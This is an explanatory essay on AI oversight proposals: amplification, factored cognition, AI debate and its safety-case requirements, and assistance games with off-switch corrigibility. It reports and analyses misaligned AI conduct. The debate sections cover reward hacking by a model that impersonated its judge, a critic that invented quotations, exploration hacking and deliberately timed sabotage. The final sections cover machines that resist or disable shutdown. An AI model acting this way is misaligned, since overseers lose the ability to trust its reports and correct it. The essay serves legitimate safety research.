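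Christiano's replies show that he no longer held some of the positions Yudkowsky was attacking, so the argument about perfect imitation loses much of its force. But Christiano avoided that argument by relying on two other things that nobody knew how to do. His replies don't supply the single consistent setting that Yudkowsky asked for, though Yudkowsky didn't prove that none exists. Yudkowsky said he remained excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano answered that nobody was claiming to be done with the problem.

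### Small pieces or large ones?

One variable gets its own argument in the prize thread: how much should each person or copy see at once?

Small pieces are safer because a long, unusual message might manipulate the person who reads it or persuade them of something absurd. If each person sees only short, simple questions, developers have a better chance of covering all the inputs that could cause problems. Christiano was willing to go as far as an overseer who could answer only the billion most common queries.

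Splitting a problem into small pieces loses knowledge that people can apply only to the whole. A good translator can understand a sentence without being able to write down everything that went into the judgment. If twenty people each see one or two words, none of them can use that knowledge. Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) extends this point to corrigibility. To be helpful and keep a user in control, a person needs a picture of the user, a sense of what they probably meant, and judgment about how to balance their request against their values. People can't fully explain how they do this, so an overseer built from tiny pieces would probably be too literal to do it well. The system could try to learn corrigibility from people outside it, but showing them large pieces might corrupt them, and showing them small ones would leave out the same information as before. This argument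 and the discussion around it won the largest share of the prize money.

A commenter in the thread said the scheme could be aligned if it broke tasks down far enough, or match the best systems if it didn't, "but not both at the same time". The two requirements would then conflict as described in the previous section, though nobody in the thread proved this. One reply to Dai described the two extremes the same way and said the open question was whether breaking tasks down to an intermediate degree would make the scheme both aligned enough and capable enough.

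Dividing work into small pieces may not make it safe. Eric Langlois, another prizewinner, argued that a system of people passing short messages could probably carry out any computation, as surprisingly simple computer systems often can. Even if an attacker couldn't corrupt any individual, they might find an input that makes the whole group run the attacker's program. Langlois credits William Saunders with the further point that people who see only fragments are less likely to notice the attack.

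Christiano answered the dilemma by narrowing his goal to competing with particular techniques, mainly reinforcement learning (training by reward) and methods like AlphaZero's, rather than with every possible AI system. If a rival gained an advantage by absorbing human expertise whole, he considered that a separate problem of learning from a source that might do harm, which developers would also face if they hired a human translator. He conceded that an earlier summary of his work, which promised both alignment and top performance, was slightly misleading if people count as a potentially harmful source.

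The commenter objected that a powerful reinforcement learner could learn to use any technique, so competing with it would mean competing with every technique. Christiano replied that he had to match only the optimisation the training algorithm performs, not everything the trained agent might later decide to do. Dai raised a related worry, that an assistant might hack a bank because it doesn't realise its user would mind. Christiano counted this as incompetence, not a failure of corrigibility, and thought the user could still correct the assistant.

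The narrower goal is easier to defend, but it gives up part of what made the proposal a full solution. Christiano said he expected each AI technique to have its own alignment problem, and hoped to solve one of them. The part he set aside has become more important because modern language models get much of their ability by learning to predict human writing, and they learn that ability in large pieces.

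### What the early experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on card shuffling and four other computational tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. On each task, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It also needed far less expert help. Ordinary training used tens of millions of examples, while amplification required consulting H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task.

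This is good evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success. But H was a short program, not a person, and the researchers had written it to split each task correctly. They said the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

Ought, a non-profit research lab, studied that question directly, using people and no machine learning. It calls the subject factored cognition, the study of whether many people who each see only a fragment of a task can together do it well. Ought (2020) collected claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert, such as the claim that a film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. An expert who had read the review backed each claim with quotations, or with subclaims supported by their own quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. About half of the claims were false. Judges who had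 not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

In all, the judges made 2,722 estimates for 49 sets of arguments, which had between one and five steps. Ought then looked for the cut-offs that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true:

| What the judges saw | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Share of all verdicts that were correct |
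|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step at a time, with subclaims | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Splitting the argument was only slightly more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would have been right about half the time. The results were also fragile, since other reasonable cut-offs lowered the share of accepted claims that were true from about 0.9 to 0.6. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which matters because rejecting one step rejects the whole argument. If judges independently accepted each sound step 90% of the time, they would accept a sound four-step argument only about two-thirds of the time.

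Splitting the task caused some of the mistakes. One false claim said that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations calling them "kids" and "brats". The whole review made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation did. In other cases the flaw was something missing, so no quotation could show it (debate has a related problem with obfuscated arguments). Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to help. It hoped eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books, but later turned to building a research assistant called Elicit.

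Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on longer texts in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages of fiction, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People gave feedback at each level without reading the book, which made each piece of feedback on a full summary more than 50 times cheaper.

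The researchers tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020, with two people reading each one. The best model's summaries scored six out of seven a little over 5% of the time, which matched some of the human summaries, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level carried into the final text. Extra training on the upper levels didn't help. Models trained on only the first part of each book did about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last model trained on everything was noticeably worse than the one before.

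A mistake could arise even if every step is done carefully. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that she is being asked to dance. The model was given only the passage, and its output described a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected the same problem with mystery novels, where a detail matters only because of something that happens later, and with feelings that build up through hints too small to appear in any chapter summary.

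The book project used human feedback on a real task, unlike the 2018 experiments. But it split the books by a fixed rule, so it didn't test whether models or people can find good ways to split a new problem. The researchers also left out distillation, which would have meant training one model to go straight from a book to its summary. So none of the three experiments ran the complete loop with people on a task too hard for them, or tested whether a model stays aligned through the loop. Some of the limits they found are out of date. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, while current models can process a whole novel at once and would recognize that the character was being asked to dance.

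### Weaker systems supervising stronger ones

Longer memories don't remove the problem of judging work that is beyond the overseer. More recent experiments often study this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measuring how far the strong model surpasses the weaker one. This is usually called weak-to-strong generalisation.

*EnsemW2S* (2025) adds something close to amplification. The researchers trained several weak models in turn, using only data that people could label, then combined the models' predictions for each token to teach a stronger model. The stronger model improved significantly, both on questions like those in training and on less familiar ones.

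This supports the premise that a group of weak systems can be a better teacher than any of its members, but little else that the loop depends on. The weak models pooled their predictions about the same question instead of splitting it into easier ones, so the result is not evidence about decomposition. The experiment also measured whether answers were correct without examining the models' aims, so it did not test inner alignment.

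Some alignment researchers think developers already run a version of Christiano's loop by using each trusted model to help align the next. The older model can grade the new one's answers, test it and monitor it for misbehaviour. Because the new model starts training with almost no capabilities, it is weaker than the older model for most of its training, so the older model has a chance to shape the new one's values early. If the first model is aligned and each step is small, the argument goes, each later model should be aligned too.

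In the original design, Christiano wanted the overseer to be stronger than the model in training, which is why each round begins with amplification. A single older model is weaker than the finished successor it oversees, so the practice matches the proposal only if developers first strengthen the older model by running many copies, giving them more time or adding human help. One defender of Christiano's approach, commenting on Yudkowsky's critique, thought that an overseer slightly less capable than its student might still be good enough.

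Critics worry that one model in the line could be misaligned and hide it. Such a model could try to align its successor to itself instead of to people, even if it couldn't seize power on its own. This would be worse than the random errors in the calculation above, because the faulty model would also be working to keep the repair rate low. Supporters reply that a saboteur would have to get past all of developers' other checks, including tools that read a model's internal activity and monitors that read its written reasoning. But developers would still have to fix any misalignment they detected, and training a model against the detector may only teach it to avoid detection. People still do much of the reviewing, so the line of models has not yet had to work without them.

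The two sides also disagree about whether the steps between models are staying small. If AI ability is growing exponentially, the gap between each model and its predecessor might be widening, which would make oversight harder each time. But whether growth looks exponential depends on how ability is measured. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, while ratings based on how often one model beats another have risen in roughly a straight line. Neither measures how often an older model catches a fault in a newer one. Developers can test that directly by planting faults in the newer model, but only faults they already know how to plant.

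## What does debate need besides a good debate game?

Debate gives the job of finding a model's mistakes to another AI system, one as capable as the system it criticises.

In debate, developers have two copies of a model argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model standing in for a person. One copy, Alice, answers a question and the other, Bob, attacks the answer. Whichever copy convinces the judge gets the reward, and the developers train both on the results. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that this would favour honesty, because a liar must defend every part of a false story while the opponent only has to refute one part.

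*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. Alice submits a change to a program that is too large for the judge to review. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes a step that calls a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. The judge can now settle the debate by checking a version number.

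A debate covers only one of the many exchanges the two sides could have had. A single game of Go also covers very few of the possible positions, but it is still some evidence of who the better player is. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a debate can lead a judge with little computing power to the right answer on problems far too big for that judge to check. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

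Experiments with real models partly support the hope. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But their arguments could be more elaborate and of higher quality when they argued against their beliefs, so a judge who rewards sophistication may pick the wrong side.

### Four claims that must all be true

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. In their own proposal, they listed what debate requires and marked where the evidence was missing, whereas Yudkowsky had to work out amplification's requirements for himself.

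In their summary, outer alignment needs debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. If developers also keep training the model while it is in use, they get enough inner alignment for settings where a few mistakes do little harm.

The setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for research. One copy advises the staff and can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on a task that would take a person a week or two. It sends back something like a research paper, then the company resets the data centre. Questions that call for value judgements are out of scope. This is much less ambitious than solving AI alignment, but the argument still needs four claims.

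The company must show that training has taught the model to play the game well, meaning that it has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. The main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Bob might know a decisive objection and never raise it. Scores would level off as if training had succeeded, and the judge would go on rewarding a wrong answer. An exploration guarantee would rule this out, but nobody knows how to get one. One idea is to hold one debater fixed and keep training the other. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

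Good play must also produce correct answers. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every argument and counterargument and asks the judge about every branch. The real debate has to reach nearly the same verdicts as the exhaustive one, and those verdicts have to be right. Obfuscated arguments could make the two debates reach different verdicts. The exhaustive debate could be wrong if the judges share a bias, since training averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones, or if a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches. If good play doesn't produce correct answers, training the model to play well does harm, because it makes the model better at misleading the judge.

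The error rate must also stay low after deployment. A model could answer honestly in training and change its behaviour afterwards, which would make the evidence from training worthless. The company therefore keeps running debates on the model's answers and actions, and retrains the model on the results.

Finally, the remaining errors must be too few to cause a disaster. UK AISI assumes that each error is as harmful as a skilled saboteur could make it, and counts how many a saboteur would need. Suppose one run in the data centre involves 1,000 actions, and sabotaging the research takes five bad ones. If the model errs at random once in 1,000 actions, about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more errors. If it errs once in 100, about 97% will. A model that could choose when to err could sabotage the research even at the lower rate. Over 100 runs, that rate allows 100 errors, and the model could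 make them all in one run. This is why the company has to reset the data centre and stop the runs from coordinating.

The last two claims both assume that no single error does much harm. If one mistake can be catastrophic, retraining afterwards comes too late and a low error rate is not enough. UK AISI says both claims would fail in such a setting, and that its low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. It hopes that early systems in a setting like the data centre could help align the later ones. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case from their sketch with current techniques.

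### Flaws that neither debater can find

Experiments with people revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, had human debaters argue about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She changed the rules to stop several ways a dishonest debater could win, but one remained. As Irving described it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, the dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right. The honest debater could tell it was wrong but couldn't say where, and the dishonest debater would reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020.

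For example, Alice claims that 8,633 is prime, although it is 89 × 97. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 93 for 8,633. So Alice splits her claim into nine: there is no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on, ending with none from 81 to 92. The first eight are true. Bob wins by choosing the ninth and naming 89.

If the number has 600 digits, a quick test can still show that it isn't prime without finding a factor, so both debaters know that one of the nine claims is false. To learn which, they would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Bob therefore has to guess. His chance of staying on the right branch for three rounds is only 1 in 729, and narrowing such a range to a single number takes more than 300 rounds. Alice nearly always wins, even though both debaters know her claim is false.

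### A narrower requirement

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob (the estimator) only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, and the amount depends on how far off Bob was. They continue with the subclaim she picked, and in the last round the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimate.

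With the 600-digit number, Bob can say that the whole claim is certainly false and that each of the nine subclaims has an 8/9 chance of being true. These numbers are consistent because he believes exactly one subclaim is false and doesn't know which. Alice doesn't know either, so on average she gains nothing by betting against him, and her claim fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this in general with not much more computation than Alice uses. But their bound on his work grows about eightfold with every extra subclaim in a round, so each round can have only a few.

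The new rules put Alice at a disadvantage when she is honest. Suppose the number really is prime, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only 1/9 off on each subclaim, so Alice gains little by correcting any of them. The protocol can't distinguish this debate from the previous one, so it rejects Alice's argument in both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a stability assumption. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the main answer has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For the nine subclaims about factors, ρ is 9, so the main answer can be certain to be wrong when each subclaim has a 1/9 chance of being wrong.

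Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning ten of the 40 would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An error rate of 1/9 per study could then reverse the verdict at most 4/9 of the time. Stability also affects how many debates training needs before they provide much useful signal. That number grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds, which over three rounds is 64 for a ρ of 4 and 729 for a ρ of 9.

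So debate can prevent wins by obfuscated argument only if each question has at least one stable breakdown into parts that Alice can answer. Questions that rest on evidence from many noisy studies may often have one, while those that rest on a long proof in which every step matters may not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to proof-checking software.

If a question has no stable breakdown, developers miss a correct answer rather than get a false one. That is a better failure, but a system that rejects too many good arguments would not be competitive. UK AISI did not yet know how to show that the questions a research assistant would face have stable breakdowns, and left that box in its diagram empty.

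An earlier version of the theorem contained an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. It guarantees only that honesty benefits a debater on average, not that the judge gets every question right. Irving, who worked on both the protocol and the safety case, told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

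### Experiments with judges and debaters

There is now some direct evidence on the requirement for good human input. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged exchanges about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, left it at about 50%. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

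This shows that debate can correct people who start out wrong, but judges who are wrong two times in five are still a poor source of rewards. The researchers also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that claim rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

Training takes far more verdicts than people can give, so developers would need AI judges too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

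None of these experiments trained the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that did, using competition-style mathematics problems and a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the Gemini model being trained, called Alice, wrote a solution, and the judge rewarded it if it looked correct. Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Alice's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

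In the debate version, Bob criticised each solution before the judge decided, and any reward that Alice lost went to him. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her using the true answers. Bob raised the peak only slightly, but with him Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more, because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

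Bob needed restrictions too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which worked but also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because he learned from the reward to nitpick anyway. When they weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

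In one of their side experiments, Bob was given the true answers during training. He quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This bears directly on the original hope for debate, because refuting a lie may be easier in principle than defending it and still be hard when the judge is stubborn.

It isn't clear that Bob needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On 28 coding, proof and puzzle questions, where judge hacking occurred, adding a critic reduced it, but selecting for stronger critiques made no detectable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that using critics they hadn't trained was no better than having no critic. The results may be compatible because Arcadia's method applies less optimization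 pressure than real training and can't produce tricks that work across many questions.

Prover-estimator debate has had a much harsher test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play it on questions about long reading passages. The estimator never became reliably accurate, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities close to 50%.

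Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory don't necessarily produce behavior that models can learn in training. They regard the failure as structural, not just a matter of scale. I think their evidence for this is weak, because the models were too small to write coherent subclaims and the debates were too shallow for obfuscation to arise. Larger models might do better, but Irving says that even current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument. Therefore, no training run has succeeded with the protocol that is supposed to close the largest theoretical gap in debate.

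### Does dividing the work remove the conjunction?

UK AISI turned the gaps in its sketch into separate research questions. Complexity theorists could look for protocols that need less stability, learning theorists could study whether training reaches an equilibrium, and cognitive scientists could work on how to get better verdicts from human judges. In its research agenda, the institute describes most of these questions as "parallelizable and modular", meaning that people can work on one without waiting for the others or understanding the whole safety case. For example, interpretability researchers can look for ways to find the inputs that make a model misbehave while debate researchers assume that such a method exists.

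Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, hopes that most of the questions would still matter if another oversight method replaced debate. A commenter who didn't expect debate to work agreed that the agenda led to broadly useful problems. If they are right, many of these questions are separable in the sense used here.

The safety case still needs every part to succeed, because a result that assumes somebody else's success holds only if they do succeed. But more people can now try. Suppose the case has four independent gaps, and each attempt has a 0.3 chance of closing the gap it targets. With one attempt at each gap, the chance of closing all four is 0.008. With three independent attempts at each, it is about 0.19. Pfau wants to fund as many attempts as possible, and by this calculation that would help a great deal, but the plan would still probably fail.

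The gaps also affect each other. An exploration guarantee helps much less if the judge rewards the wrong answers. Closing one gap can also open another. Some older debate protocols let Bob cross-examine Alice, which catches her if she changes the meaning of a word between branches. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments but loses this protection, so researchers still need a protocol that does both. The word limits in Kenton and colleagues' experiment involve a similar tradeoff, because they protect the judge by making the critic less informative.

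In 2026 Irving, Pfau and others from the institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, to found a non-profit called Resolution. They wanted one large organisation partly because they expected the areas of research to affect each other. They point out that a debate game with a safe equilibrium is useless if practical training can't reach it, so the people who design the games need to work with the people who study training. They also expect partial success in one area to make up for partial failure in another. For example, if a game's honest equilibrium were easy to reach, developers could manage with a weaker theory of training. Each requirement would then be less demanding than it looks on the institute's diagram, but only for researchers who know how much progress the others have made.

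## What must hold at once for an assistance game to keep an AI system safe?

Amplification and debate are meant to help people judge what an AI system produces. An assistance game instead gives the system the aim of satisfying a person whose wishes it has to infer.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped invent assistance games, built a plan for advanced AI around them in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them mainly from how people behave. Russell hopes such a machine would let people switch it off even if it were much more intelligent than they are.

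### How the game works

A simpler idea, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to have a robot watch people, infer their goals and adopt those goals itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out two flaws in it. First, a robot that watched somebody in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

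Their game has a set of states S, a set of actions for each player, and a rule T that gives the probability of each next state. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R, a starting distribution P₀ and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. At the start, chance picks a state and a parameter θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stands for whatever she cares about that the robot doesn't know. At each step t, both see the state s, choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ, and receive the same reward. They try to maximise the expected value of

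Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)

The shared reward is enough to make it worthwhile for the human to teach the robot. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. She can make two items herself, and the robot will then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Making two staples would give her 1.02, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

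Because θ is the only thing hidden from the robot, the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. This makes the best pair of strategies much easier to compute, but the calculation assumes that somebody can program the human's strategy as well as the robot's, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible. In practice, designers model how people behave and look for the robot's best response to that model.

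### Why an uncertain machine keeps its off switch

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that is unsure of its goal. It can take an action without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it.

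Suppose the machine's proposed action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits and she always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine does better by leaving her able to switch it off because her decision gives it information it doesn't have.

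If she errs a quarter of the time, she allows three-quarters of the good actions and a quarter of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, which is still the best option. But a machine that is 99% sure of the +10 expects 9.7 from acting and only about 7.4 from waiting, so it stops deferring:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs a quarter of the time |
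|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

If the human errs a quarter of the time, the machine waits only when its confidence is between 40% and about 86%. At 99% confidence, it would wait only for someone who errs less than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the machine than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks its action might be good and might be bad. A machine that is certain of the reward defers only to a perfectly rational human. Refusing to defer isn't always a fault, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds much the same when the human signals her preferences to the machine. If her rationality is limited, the machine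 keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

If designers make a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants, it defers more but is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. A company competing to sell capable assistants would therefore have a reason to remove some of the uncertainty that makes them defer.

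The result also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the machine's payoff and that the game is played once. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) finds that small changes to either assumption, or to the assumption that the human is rational, can make the machine resist correction. In the example, a machine with 99% confidence gains only 0.2 by waiting for a perfect human, so it would stop asking if each question reduced its payoff by more than that.

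Russell's plan needs much more than this small game provides. The true reward must be among the possibilities the machine considers, and its model of human behaviour must be right. The machine must remain uncertain enough for a human's decision to matter. Developers must be able to solve the game for real tasks, and a trained network must actually carry out the reasoning. The original off-switch game also assumed that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows.

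### A reward the machine never considered

Suppose the machine in the example had no hypothesis in which the action was harmful. It would give that possibility a probability of zero, and no evidence could raise it. If the human reached for the switch, the machine would treat this as one of her mistakes.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programming error can have the same effect. In one of its games, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. One time in ten, the reward function has a sign error, and the machine reads the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action regardless of what the human says. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which outweighs anything she could win in the others.

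Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. Carey tried hard-coding obedience, which worked until the machine was able to avoid situations where its overseer could use the switch. A large reward for shutting down made even the correctly programmed machine switch itself off. Carey also tried making the reward for shutting down equal to the machine's expected reward for carrying on. This was enough if avoiding the switch reduced the machine's reward, but not if it increased the reward even slightly.

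Another proposed safeguard lets the machine act independently only after it has predicted the human's choices accurately for a while. Carey imagines a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It would predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the test and then carry out the bad action every time.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the machine could start with a prior (its initial probabilities) broad enough to give every possible reward function some chance. But Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would have to use approximations, and those would have to be right as well. The first requirement therefore conflicts with the need to solve the game, because the more possible rewards the machine considers, the harder it is to work out what to do.

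A bug could defeat almost any alignment method, as defenders also point out, but an off switch is supposed to work when something else has gone wrong. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that people could verify separately and that would work despite serious errors in the rest of the program. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

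Even if the true reward is on the machine's list, the machine has to identify it from what people do. That requires a model of how people's choices relate to their preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines the three most common models. One assumes that people always choose the best action, and the other two allow some randomness. The real relationship is much more complicated than any of them, so the paper works out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before the machine infers the wrong reward.

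Some wrong assumptions about the human do less harm than others. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a robot that takes people's actions at face value with one that assumes they are trying to teach it. In the staple example, a human who makes one of each as a lesson will get 50 of each even from a robot that doesn't expect a lesson. If she makes two staples without meaning to teach, a robot that expects a lesson will make 90 more. The paper proves that in every game with a shared reward, a human who teaches a robot that doesn't expect it does better than a human who isn't teaching a robot that does.

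A good model of human error also gives the machine a reason to disobey. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts earlier work by Milli and colleagues, which found that a machine can serve an imperfect person better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal instructions. But a machine with a bad model would also disobey when it wrongly calculated that this served the person better. Someone who saw only the disobedience couldn't tell whether the machine's model was good or bad.

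### Fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, raised the best-known objection to Russell's plan, the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it is uncertain could instead prevent a shutdown, learn what it needs to know and then act without deferring.

In the off-switch example, suppose the machine can disable the switch and study the human until it knows whether the action is good. This is worth 6, minus the value lost by studying her. Waiting for a human who errs a quarter of the time is worth 2.5, so the machine will disable the switch unless studying her loses more than 3.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2016 that their game is limited because the human's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information.

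If the machine's hypotheses include the truth, the human benefits too, because she gets the 6. The danger is that the hypotheses leave out the truth. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI whose makers have partly succeeded. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. Its makers hope it will let them shut it down, because they would go on to fill the universe with things they like, many of them in the right colour. Instead it asks what the colour is, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

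The machine defers to people because it thinks their decisions carry information about what it should do. But it can learn from their behaviour until it no longer needs them, and a machine that expects to learn enough later may resist shutdown now to protect what it will be able to do then. Making the machine believe that it can't learn any more by watching people would not solve this, because it would also remove the machine's reason to defer.

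Russell replied that the machine would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. He also thought the critics undervalued the step from writing down human values to writing down a way to learn them. He compared it to answering a request for the square root of a trillion-digit number with an algorithm that provably finds it, which is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But the off switch is unnecessary if the rule is perfect, and if the rule leads to the wrong values, the machine will pursue them and resist correction.

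Other defenders say that this is just the problem of the wrong prior. They argue that if a machine's hypotheses include the truth, then once it has learned everything, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be bad for people. That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't fix the plan, because many researchers wanted an off switch in case the prior was wrong, as they expected it to be. If the machine can learn enough without the switch, its deference and its values both depend on the prior being right, and both can fail together.

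A more modest hope is that cognitive science will keep pace with AI, so that developers always have a model of human preferences that is good enough for the systems they are building. Assistance games would then give developers more time, but they would no longer be a complete solution.

### When the human sees less than the machine

A human's decision is less useful to a machine that knows things she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which someone wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

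| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

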